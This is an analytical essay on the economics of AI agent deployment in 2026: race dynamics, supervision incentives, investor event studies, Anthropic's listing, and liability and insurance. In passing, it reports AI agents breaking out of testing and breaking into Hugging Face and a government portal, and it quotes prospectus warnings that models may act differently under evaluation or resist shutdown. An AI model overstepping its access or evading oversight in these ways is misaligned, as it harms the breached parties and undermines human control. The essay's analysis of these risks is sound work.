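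A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its priorities than the measures it lists. Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new model to improve its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The delay shows that speed was not Anthropic's only concern, but it protected the company's lead as well as the public, because a stolen model would also help competitors. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of resisting competitive pressure, because OpenAI gave up sales just after Anthropic had released a strong new model.

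### China as a reason not to slow down

The US government's main argument against slowing AI development is that China would not slow down too. President Trump said in September that calls for a slowdown were part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* reports that Trump also said whoever wins AI wins, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said nothing else would matter if China took the lead.

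Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts part of this argument. In his essay calling for slower progress, he wrote that not building AI could leave it in the hands of authoritarian powers, and he asked the US to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected, saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the US also denied China the computing power to build advanced AI.

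How long a developer can slow down alone depends on its lead over competitors. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download, including China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trail the best paid models by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. A US company could therefore wait six weeks and probably stay ahead. It could not take the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the danger unless Chinese developers also slowed down or chip restrictions held them back.

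A model from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, describes when two countries would pause AI development. Depending on the size of the lead, the prize for winning and the harm from losing control, both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but don't trust each other, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's essay assumes the follower will sprint. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but taking away its chips does not.

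An incident could therefore help if it frightened the country that was behind, but China's response in September suggests that it may do the opposite. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that "certain nations and organizations" would use AI systems that find security flaws and carry out complex hacking against China. A government that sees a break-in as evidence of what a rival's weapon can do has a reason to speed up its own AI development.

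*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects to the whole argument for racing. It points out that a country that races has less time for safety research at each level of capability, and is less willing to hold back when that research falls behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might come to accept a more than 10 per cent risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to trail a rival.

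Even if the China argument is sound, it applies to how fast developers build new models. It is not a reason for an American insurer to stop checking its claims agents. OpenAI took ten days to notice what its agents were doing, and that delay gave the United States no advantage over China.

### Pressure on the companies that use agents

The best figures on companies that use agents come from IBM's June 2026 survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, described in ITPro's *CIOs and CTOs are making high-stakes decisions with incomplete information*. Eight in ten said their chief executive was driving mandates to transform the business, and 77 per cent said their use of AI was already outpacing their ability to govern it, so at least 57 per cent (80 + 77 − 100) reported both. Two-thirds said they had to take responsibility for AI systems they could not realistically supervise, and only 11 per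 cent felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected.

Their organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous year. IBM counted anything unintended or harmful that a person had to correct, so many of these were probably minor, but 17 per cent, or about nine a year, took more than four hours to contain. The executives still expected to have 38 per cent more agents by 2027. A company that deals with an agent incident every week has already included such failures in its plans and will learn little from news of another company's failure, so *d* in the two insurers' game would be small.

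The survey shows pressure from above, but not its cause. A chief executive may fear a competitor, want to please investors, or think that agents save money. The executives may also exaggerate the pressure, since it gives them an excuse for weak supervision.

Mandates to use AI tools can weaken supervision even in a company with no serious rival. Amazon's target for 80 per cent of its developers to use its AI tools every week, for example, measures only use. A developer who approves every command without reading it meets the target as well as one who checks them all, and probably finishes sooner. The effect depends on what else managers measure, since developers who were also held responsible for outages would have a reason to check.

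Some of the pressure to adopt AI comes from employees rather than management. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic told investors that people who try Claude for themselves become advocates for it at work, and that use then spreads to their teams and eventually to whole organisations. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its growth this way, but the account is plausible, and this kind of spread would not depend on competition between employers.

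### Reliability, agreements and usefulness

The insurers' game assumes that careless companies win customers. Suppose instead that customers leave an insurer whose agents make mistakes, so that both insurers earn 2.5 when only one supervises. Each insurer then does better by supervising, whatever the other does. It earns 3 instead of 2.5 if the other supervises, and 2.5 instead of 2 if the other doesn't. Amodei has this kind of market in mind when he calls for a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety, and Anthropic told investors that it expected the market to reward safe systems.

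In IBM's survey, organisations that built controls into their AI systems had 25 per cent fewer incidents than those that relied on manual governance, and ran 16 times as many agents. If the first figure covers all of an organisation's incidents, they had about a twentieth as many incidents per agent (0.75 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.047). The controls may explain little of this difference, since better-run companies may be better at both preventing incidents and deploying agents. IBM also sells tools for governing AI, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Even so, the figures count against the assumption that a company has to give up supervision to use agents widely.

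Customers can reward reliability only if they can observe it, and most have no failure rates to compare. Even Australia's government learned of the Medicare breach only 84 days after it happened. Prices are easier to compare. On Vercel, a platform that routes developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled more than half of all text in August, up from 13 per cent in April, according to TechCentral.ie. Anthropic, which charges more, still received nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Some customers will evidently pay extra for a better model, though perhaps more for its ability than its safety.

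Rivals can also avoid this outcome by agreeing to supervise. If the two insurers compete every year, each can promise to supervise for as long as the other does. An insurer that breaks the promise gains 1 in the first year, earning 4 instead of 3, and loses 1 in every later year, earning 2 instead of 3. If each year's profit is worth a fraction *δ* of the profit a year earlier, the later losses add up to *δ* ÷ (1 − *δ*), which at least cancels the first-year gain whenever *δ* is at least one half. Few companies discount next year's profit by more than half.

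It is hard to find out who has broken the promise. One insurer cannot see whether the other's staff read their approval prompts. The New Indian Express makes the same point about developers by comparing them with the countries that banned nuclear tests in 1963. Their treaty left out underground tests, which nobody could detect from a distance, and a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering customers' questions. Developers who expect one of them to win for good have a further problem, because the loser would have no later chance to retaliate. Max Tegmark, an AI safety campaigner, described the companies' leaders to Hindustan Times as well-meaning people trapped in a race to the bottom, and urged them to seek legally binding commitments.

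Developers can show some restraint without an agreement. Anthropic has delayed its next model by at least six weeks on its own, although thezvi concluded from the prospectus that it would let outside evaluators in but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The delay was short compared with what Amodei had argued for, which is roughly what Gan's model predicts for a developer acting alone.

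Much of the use of agents might occur even without competitive pressure. The shop owner whose agent fixes the discount codes would save an afternoon's work even if the shop had no competitors. Reading each approval prompt takes time whether or not competitors read theirs. Growth in the use of agents after July 2026 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a competitive race.

Comparing companies that have rivals with organisations that have none would help separate these explanations. If a city's only water supplier adopted agents for its office work as quickly as an online retailer did, and supervised them as loosely, competition would explain little. Timing would help too. If companies are racing to keep up with each other, an insurer is likely to relax its approval rules soon after a rival does, even if the agents have not improved. If reliability wins customers, an insurer whose agents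 fail publicly is likely to lose business to competitors with better records, and not only to cheaper ones.

A rule requiring every company in an industry to supervise its agents closely would be the most informative test of why companies dropped supervision. Companies that dropped it only to keep up with their rivals should welcome the rule, because they would earn more if everyone supervised, just as each of the two insurers would earn 3 instead of 2. Companies that dropped it because checking was not worth the time would look for ways around the rule, even if all their competitors obeyed it.

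## How investors reacted

AI developers depend on investors for the money to build and run their models. If an agent failure frightened investors, developers might have to slow down for lack of money, even if their customers carried on as before. In July 2026, chip makers' shares rose slightly on the day after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. In September, they fell almost 6 per cent on the first trading day after leading developers called for slower progress. These reactions suggest, though less strongly than they may appear to, that investors fear slower progress more than failures.

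### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for many reasons. An *event study* estimates how much of a move came from one piece of news. The researcher predicts how a share would have moved, given what the whole market did that day, and subtracts the prediction from what happened. The difference is the *abnormal return*:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

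*β* is the share's sensitivity to the market, so a share with a *β* of 2 tends to move 2 per cent when the market moves 1 per cent. *α* is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from prices in the months before the event. If a share with a *β* of 2 and an *α* of zero falls 5 per cent on a day when the market falls 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −5 − (2 × −1) = −3 per cent.

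The method attributes the whole 3 per cent to the event, so it works only if nothing else specific to that share moved its price that day. The researcher has to choose the day on which investors learned the news. They also need to know how large the share's abnormal returns are on ordinary days, because a 3 per cent fall that would be unusual for a water company would be routine for a small biotechnology company.

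### July 22 and September 14

OpenAI made its admission on Tuesday, July 21. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) appeared at 6:23 p.m. in New York, more than two hours after the stock market closed, so most investors probably could not act on the news until July 22. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which covers 30 chip companies, rose 0.4 per cent that day. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 0.14 per cent, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains many technology companies, fell 0.57 per cent. The Business Times' *Wall Street indices dip with technology earnings, rising oil in focus*, a Reuters market report, named company earnings and the oil price as investors' main concerns and did not mention OpenAI.

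September 14 was the first trading day after Amodei's essay, which Altman and Musk had endorsed over the weekend. The chip index closed down 5.86 per cent at 11,131.28, according to NOWnews' *AI晶片股遭拋售！油價及美債殖利率雙飆、美股齊跌 費半重摔近6%*. All 30 stocks in it fell, and 金融界's *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026) calls it the index's largest one-day fall since July 1. 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (2026) reported that the index was already down 6 per cent eleven minutes after the market opened, so whatever caused the fall probably happened over the weekend.

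The table applies the formula to both days, with the S&P 500 as the market. It assumes an *α* of zero and a *β* of 2 for the chip index and 1.2 for the Nasdaq.

| Day and index | Actual return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22, chip index | +0.40% | −0.28% | +0.68% |
| July 22, Nasdaq | −0.57% | −0.17% | −0.40% |
| September 14, chip index | −5.86% | −0.96% | −4.90% |
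| September 14, Nasdaq | −0.56% | −0.58% | +0.02% |

The chip index's abnormal return depends little on the assumed sensitivity. For any *β* between 1 and 3, it is between +0.5 and +0.8 per cent in July and between −5.4 and −4.4 per cent in September. The S&P 500 contains Nvidia and other chip makers, so the market return already includes part of their fall, and the September figure may slightly understate the effect.

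The choice of index matters much more. On the Nasdaq, the day after the breach was the worse of the two, and the call for a slowdown had no visible effect. Taken alone, the Nasdaq results could suggest that investors fear failures more than slower progress, but an abnormal return of −0.4 per cent is too small to be strong evidence.

Large moves in chip shares were common that summer. The chip index rose 5.2 per cent on July 21 after a report that the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC planned to raise its prices, according to finanzen.at's *ROUNDUP/Aktien New York Schluss* (2026). On July 30, the day Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins, the index was up 9 per cent during trading, 每日经济新闻 reported. The break-ins are not a plausible cause of that rise. If the index's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation, a measure of their usual size, of 3 percentage points, the September fall would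 be about 1.6 standard deviations from zero, short of the roughly 2 that researchers usually require before ruling out chance.

The event date is also debatable. Metz notes in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on July 16. That day fell within a three-day slide that left the chip index in a bear market, so a study using that date would find falling prices. But Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent was responsible, and investors had little reason to connect the intrusion with a leading developer.

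### Prices in the following month

By August 21, the S&P 500 had risen 2.3 per cent from its July 22 close and the Nasdaq 1.9 per cent, based on closing levels in The Straits Times' *Wall St rises on the day but falls for the week*. The chip index also rose at first, from a close of roughly 12,340 on July 23 to roughly 12,620 on August 17, as inferred from 每日经济新闻 headlines that give its level and percentage fall during trading. It then weakened for reasons unrelated to agents. On August 24, the memory-chip maker Micron fell nearly 6 per cent on reports that the US government might let Apple buy from Chinese suppliers, according to Wiredesk's *US stocks mixed as chipmakers slide ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

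The chip index had recovered from its September fall by October 13, when it closed at 12,208.80, according to 聯合新聞網's *美股收盤／標普持平、費半跌幅收斂*. That was 9.7 per cent above its September 14 close and 3.3 per cent above its close before the fall. The S&P 500 had risen 1.9 per cent since the close before the fall, so with a *β* of 2, the chip index would be expected to rise 3.9 per cent. Its abnormal return over the whole month was therefore only about −0.6 per cent. Investors may have decided that no slowdown was coming, or better news may have outweighed their worry about one.

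A slightly later end date would give a much worse result. October 13 was the fifth day of an eight-day slide, the chip index's longest since 2008, in which it lost about 15.7 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back*. By October 16 the index was back near its September 14 level. The article attributes the slide to interest rates and unease over how companies would pay for AI. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and had about $50 billion of debt, lost more than a quarter of its value in a week. Doubts about financing evidently moved chip shares more than the call for a slowdown did.

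### Chip makers and their customers

Individual companies' share prices help show what worried investors. The July figures in the table come from 鉅亨網's *〈美股盤後〉油價飆升 標普那指收跌* and the September figures from 經濟通's *《國金頭條》美股三大指數跌* (2026).

| Company | July 22 | September 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (chips) | +2.3% | −3.4% |
| Broadcom (chips) | +2.7% | −4.8% |
| AMD (chips) | +1.5% | −4.4% |
| Micron (memory chips) | −1.2% | −5.3% |
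| Alphabet (Google's parent) | −1.5% | +3.2% |
| Meta | −2.6% | +2.7% |
| Microsoft | −1.9% | nearly +2% |
| Amazon | −1.1% | −1.3% |

On September 14, shares in most of the big chip buyers rose while shares in the sellers fell. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) includes an explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson. The large cloud companies have to keep building data centres if AI keeps improving fast, but if progress slows, they can stop building and earn money from the ones they have. Their cash flow then rises, as Amazon's did when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers could use a slowdown to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

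Shares in Alphabet and Meta, which both develop AI, rose on a day when investors were said to fear an AI slowdown. The price moves fit a narrower fear that companies would buy fewer chips. The office software makers ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday also rose, by between 4 and 7.4 per cent, after weeks of investor worry about competition from AI companies, according to The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026).

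The split between buyers and sellers also makes it less likely that interest rates caused most of the fall. That day the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2023, and traders put the chance of a rate rise that week at about 90 per cent. An event study removes the effect of such news on the average share, but chip makers could suffer more than average because many of their customers borrow to build data centres. Higher rates do not obviously explain why Alphabet and Meta rose, though. The call for a slowdown better explains most of the day's fall, and analysts quoted at the time treated it as the main cause.

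Those analysts disagreed about whether a slowdown would happen. Luria pointed out that no developer had announced a halt to training. *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Deutsche Bank found it hard to imagine companies stepping back while their rivals pushed ahead, and that the investor Michael Burry dismissed the warnings as "hype and puffery" and a cover for slowing growth. According to finanzen.at, Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS did not expect a large slowdown either, but still called the debate a significant new risk for chip makers. Share prices can fall because of a small chance of a large loss, so the fall does not show that most investors expected developers to slow down.

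The July result is even harder to interpret, because investors could have been very worried by the breach and still had no reason to sell chip shares. OpenAI and Hugging Face were both unlisted, so investors who thought less of either company had no shares in it to sell. The breach could affect Nvidia only by changing how many chips its customers would buy, whereas the September essay bore directly on that. Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese company that owns part of OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2 per cent on September 14, and their abnormal return after OpenAI's July admission would be more informative than the chip index's.

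The two events are also connected, because Amodei gave the Hugging Face breach as one of his reasons for slowing down. Part of the September fall may therefore be a delayed effect of the breach, by way of the developers' response to it. Cybersecurity companies' shares also moved late. The National (2026) reported no solid sign of a surge in the days after OpenAI's admission, but on September 14 CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Okta rose 12 to 14 per cent. Investors apparently took the danger from agents more seriously after the heads of the leading developers described it.

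### Studies of data breaches

Event studies of data breaches usually examine the company that suffered the breach. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost an average of 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of the announcement, while companies that sold security products gained 1.36 per cent. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found a significant fall in market value when outsiders gained access to confidential data, but no significant fall when the breach didn't involve confidential data.

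These results suggest that investors react modestly to failures when they can expect the listed company to pay for them. They also suggest that a break-in involving an AI agent would probably lower a listed company's share price if it exposed the company's customer records, but might not if it exposed unpublished statistics.

Breach studies can also detect smaller effects than a comparison of two days can, because they average many events and unrelated news tends to cancel out. If daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a single event has to move a share price by about 6 per cent to be distinguishable from chance. The average of 100 unrelated events has a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √100 = 0.3 points, so an effect of 0.6 per cent would be detectable. An effect as large as the one Cavusoglu and colleagues found could have occurred on July 22 without being detectable.

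Meta's admission on August 5 and Google's on September 18 would be closer equivalents, since Meta and Google's parent are both publicly traded. But a single break-in is small compared with everything else that affects companies that size.

### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI had planned to list its shares on the stock market, but in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing safety. At a company event later that month, he said that going public during a big change in models' abilities and safety requirements could pressure OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety (Mint, 2026). He said the company would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models.

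The concern is reasonable, but staying private removes only part of the pressure. At the time, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return. Staying private also meant OpenAI did not have to publish its finances in a year of heavy spending. Other leaders at the company seem less attached to the safety condition. Its president, Greg Brockman, thought OpenAI would be ready to list by 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). If OpenAI lists next year without the safety claims Altman described, his stated reason will look less convincing.

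OpenAI first asked private investors for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and, after bargaining, came close to a deal at $1.2 trillion, according to The Daily Upside's *Anthropic’s IPO Stares Down a Wobbly AI Trade*. Freedom Bunker's *Is Anthropic About To Delay The Biggest IPO Ever?* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that by early November OpenAI had secured only $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought, at an adjusted valuation of $1.25 trillion. The reports do not cover whether the break-ins influenced anyone who held back. Investors were becoming warier of AI companies in general that autumn, so the shortfall is poor evidence of a reaction to OpenAI's agents.

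### Anthropic's price

Anthropic went ahead with its listing. It warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might notice they were being evaluated and behave differently, or might resist being shut down. In the version Reuters saw, 80 of the 261 pages dealt with risks and 48 described the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors*.

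The table shows how the expected price changed before the listing and what price Anthropic obtained. A *fully diluted* valuation also counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. It is unclear whether the early estimates are fully diluted, so comparisons with them are approximate.

| 2026 | Valuation of Anthropic | Reported influence |
|---|---|---|
| Early October | Up to $2 trillion | Earlier growth |
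| Mid-October | $1.4–1.5 trillion | Slower revenue growth; cost of financing AI |
| After November 5 | $1.2–1.3 trillion; for some, $1.1 trillion | A 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies |
| November 18, sale at $83 a share | About $1.5 trillion, fully diluted | Strong demand |
| November 19, close at $97.17 | About $1.8 trillion, fully diluted | First day of trading |

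CNA's *Exclusive-Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say* reports that investors were disappointed by Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter. The November estimates fell with the wider market, a drop the Journal linked to newly elected lawmakers sceptical of AI and to local bans on data centres. CNA, Freedom Bunker and The Paypers all explain the lower estimates without mentioning Anthropic's break-ins or the safety of its models. Safety could still have mattered indirectly, since weaker models contributed to the slower growth and the company had delayed some training to improve its security.

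Anthropic sold its shares above its range of $70 to $78, raising about $81 billion from the public and $26 billion more from seven technology companies. By then, it had been public for three weeks that the company had delayed training a new model by more than a month. If investors feared slower progress above all, that disclosure should have lowered the price. It may have lowered it slightly, but demand was strong enough to hide the effect. Investors seem to tolerate a delay of weeks at a company whose products are selling well.

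The high price doesn't show what investors thought about safety either. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which automatically buy whatever their index contains, would buy up to 30 per cent of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Other buyers may have wanted a stake in a leading AI company when no other was for sale. One private investor's reason for caution was closer to the subject of agent failures. Ben Pfeiffer, an entrepreneur who uses Claude in his business, told the Journal that people were wary after falling share prices and a string of prominent technology outages, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. He still wanted more shares, at a lower price.

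### Three views on safety and value

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued in September that investors would demand a substantial discount if the developers' safety claims were true, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital saw "huge appetite to invest in the AI leaders". Gerstner had a reason to encourage buyers because he had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, but the demand for Anthropic's shares proved him right.

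Palihapitiya could still be right despite the demand for Anthropic's shares, because a sensible discount for safety risk could be too small to notice. If investors saw a 5 per cent chance that a safety failure would wipe out the company, its shares should be worth about 5 per cent less. On a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $75 billion. Estimates of Anthropic's value changed by several times that amount within weeks for other reasons.

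The gravest risks in the prospectus may be the ones that share prices reflect least. A disaster that killed everyone would destroy the value of every investment, so fear of one gives investors no reason to choose a supermarket chain over Anthropic. A breach that led to lawsuits, lost customers or a ban on one product would hurt Anthropic's shareholders but not the supermarket's. Investors therefore have a stronger financial reason to care about agents that delete customers' data than about human extinction.

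OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that releasing advanced models more slowly would not undermine the company's business or revenue growth, because "the amount of intelligence that's available in the world is massive" even if development stopped. Many companies still use agents for only a few tasks, so a developer could sell much more of what it already has. But Friar was speaking the day after the September fall and had investors to reassure. OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, after it had cancelled one model and released another that users liked less, which suggests that new models matter more than she acknowledged. If she is right, the use of existing agents could grow greatly even while releases slow.

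### From investors to deployment decisions

Investors could indirectly influence a developer's decisions, such as how many approval prompts an agent shows, by changing how much money the developer can raise and how soon it has to make a profit.

There is good evidence for both the effect on fundraising and the need for revenue. Anthropic's expected valuation fell within days of a disappointing revenue figure, and OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it had asked for. finanzen.net's *Anthropic-IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending commitments at about $901 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $71 billion due in the 12 months from October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. If sales stopped growing, the payments due in those 12 months would slightly exceed revenue. The money from the listing covers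 about a year and a half of payments at that level. Bill Gunderson of GCG Advisory Partners, an investment firm, told Reuters that Anthropic had "got to get to profitability soon".

The evidence that this pressure changes a launch is much weaker. Altman described a danger he wanted OpenAI to avoid, but did not say that investors had ever made it release a model early. Alphabet's shares fell 1.5 per cent on July 22 while investors were watching for the effects of a delayed AI model. But the company was also about to report earnings, and shares in other large technology companies fell too.

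Anthropic's shareholders cannot force a launch by vote. A single share owned by the seven founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Freedom Bunker. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its managers must weigh shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders can still sell, and a low share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees paid partly in shares. Eleven days after it listed, Anthropic announced further delays to training and release, which suggests that a listing does not immediately force a developer to hurry.

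Those delays would test investors' fears better than the chip index does, because they concern a listed developer's own decision to slow down. A study of Anthropic's shares on November 30 would be difficult, though, because the shares had traded for only six days before the announcement, too few to estimate *β* reliably, and the October filing already contained part of the news.

Even if a future failure does frighten investors, the use of agents might not fall. A developer that can't raise money for its next training run may release new models more slowly, but it still has to pay for computing. It could cover those bills by persuading customers to give more work to the agents it already sells, or by removing checks that slow those agents down. Developers with plenty of cash can more easily hold a product back, so the same failure could make them more careful.

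## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Investors, customers and managers respond to losses they bear themselves. When an agent damages another business, most of the loss may fall on that business rather than on the company that deployed the agent. The deploying company can then have sound financial reasons to keep using the agent after a failure, even if it judges the danger correctly.

### The company's share of the loss

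Suppose an agent is worth $5 million a year to a company and has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing a loss of $1,000 million. The company would pay a tenth of that loss. Outsiders, such as people whose records leaked, would bear the rest. In millions of dollars:

- expected cost to the company: 0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2
- expected cost to everyone: 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

The company deploys the agent because it expects to gain 3. Unless outsiders benefit from the agent too, everyone together is 15 worse off.

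After news of another company's failure, this company might double its estimate of the risk to 4 per cent. Its own expected cost would then be 4, still less than 5, so it would keep using the agent, even though the total expected cost would now be 40. At the original 2 per cent, it would give up the agent only if it had to pay more than a quarter of the loss.

A smaller increase in the company's share of the damage would be enough to make it supervise the agent. If close supervision costs 2 a year and cuts the chance of the loss from 2 to 0.2 per cent, it lowers the total expected loss by 18 a year. The company bears only 10 per cent of the loss, so it would save 1.8, which is less than supervision costs, and it leaves the agent unsupervised. If its share rose to just over 11 per cent (2 ÷ 18), supervision would save it more than it costs. Even a company that paid for all the damage would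 keep the agent and supervise it, because after paying for supervision and the remaining expected damage it would still gain 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 a year.

Khomyn, writing in the Indian newspaper DT Next, argues that each AI developer bears a fraction of the cost of a failure and keeps the rewards of moving fast. Khomyn overstates the case in concluding that, without government standards, spending on safety will lose a company money. In the example, a check that cost 1 and prevented as much harm would still save the company 1.8, so the company has some incentive to spend on safety, though too little.

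The company's share of the loss depends on three things: the chance that victims discover the harm and trace it to the company, the chance that their claim then succeeds, and the fraction of the loss they recover. If these are 50, 40 and 50 per cent, the company pays a tenth of the loss on average (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1). The chance that victims discover the harm and trace it can be low. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Hugging Face did not at first know whose agent had attacked it. The company's wealth limits how much victims can recover. A start-up worth $50 million cannot pay for a $1 billion loss, even if a court orders it to.

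### Contracts between developers and customers

A contract can settle in advance how the developer and the deployer divide a loss. Suppose a shop owner pays $20 a month for a coding agent, under terms that limit any claim to one year's fees. If the agent deletes the customer database and the shop loses $50,000, the developer owes at most $240. The owner has a strong reason to be careful, but the developer has very little reason to be, even though it decides how the agent behaves.

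The contract does not bind people who never signed it, so a shopper whose details leaked could still sue the developer. Developers can protect themselves with an *indemnity*, a promise by the customer to cover such claims. The Future of Life Institute (2026) drafted a model law that would void contracts that require others to indemnify developers of the most advanced AI models. It would also ban liability waivers and forced arbitration.

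The National Law Review advises business customers to negotiate limits on what an agent may do alone, approval for sensitive actions, prompt notice of incidents and the right to audit the supplier. It objects to suppliers that market agents as ready for large companies while disclaiming responsibility for what they do. A large bank may be able to negotiate different terms, but a shop owner has to accept the standard ones.

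Approval clauses can also shift blame to the customer. If the customer clicked "allow" on the command that deleted the database, the developer can argue that the customer authorised it. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, so an approval prompt may protect the developer from claims more than it prevents damage.

### Negligence, defective products and strict liability

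Outsiders without a contract would often have to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, explains that showing an agent has "gone rogue" will probably not be enough. The claimant would also need evidence that the operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach or to respond once it had begun.

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that reasonable care requires a precaution if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. In the example, supervision costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 18, so a company that skips it is negligent. If courts always detected the negligence and awarded full damages, skipping supervision would cost the company 20 a year, and it would start supervising. But claimants would need to know what the company monitored and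 which warnings it ignored, and most of that evidence is in the company's logs.

Product liability, which makes a maker responsible for harm from a defective product, is another route. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, a claimant who alleges a defective design must generally prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the planted commands, so a developer that sold an agent without a comparable check might have trouble arguing that no safer design was available.

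Under *strict liability*, which the Future of Life Institute wants for frontier developers, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Under negligence law, a careful company pays nothing, so the choice of rule affects how many agents companies use. In the example, a supervised agent still has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing the loss, an expected cost of 2. If the agent were worth only 3, a company under negligence law would gain 1 after paying for supervision, but society as a whole would lose 1. Under strict liability, the company would also have to cover the expected cost of 2, so it would not deploy the agent.

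Strict liability can also lead owners to abandon agents that do more good than harm. For example, the owner of an agent that researches medicine prices would pay for all of the harm it causes but keep only part of the benefit, because patients benefit too, by saving money.

### What the victims of 2026 asked for

Hugging Face chose not to sue OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it. According to *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026), chief executive Clément Delangue instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for people building security tools. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The computing power would have gone to developers and researchers in general, so even full agreement would have been an unusual way to compensate Hugging Face.

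A public interest law group sued OpenAI in a California state court on September 29. The group claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards, according to Atkins's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026). It wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026). OpenAI's record of missed warnings is the kind of evidence that a negligence claim needs. A court order could restrict OpenAI's work directly, whether or not the court awarded damages.

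The Australian government set up a task force to check whether OpenAI had broken the law by entering the Medicare portal, though officials thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* later reported that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty.

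The developers seem to have paid little to outside parties, but the known losses were small, mostly staff time spent on investigation and repairs. The 2026 cases therefore do not show whether a court would make a developer pay for a large loss.

### Insurers before and after July 2026

Insurance can change who pays and how careful a company is. Until recently, many business policies did not mention AI, so they covered some of its mistakes by default, which insurers call "silent" cover. *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026), an AFP story published by Newsmax, reports that by March 2026 some standard policies had an "absolute AI exclusion". Other insurers were selling cover for AI errors. Munich Re insured both companies that build models and those that use them. One property company tried to insure its agent as an ordinary employee but had to buy a special policy instead.

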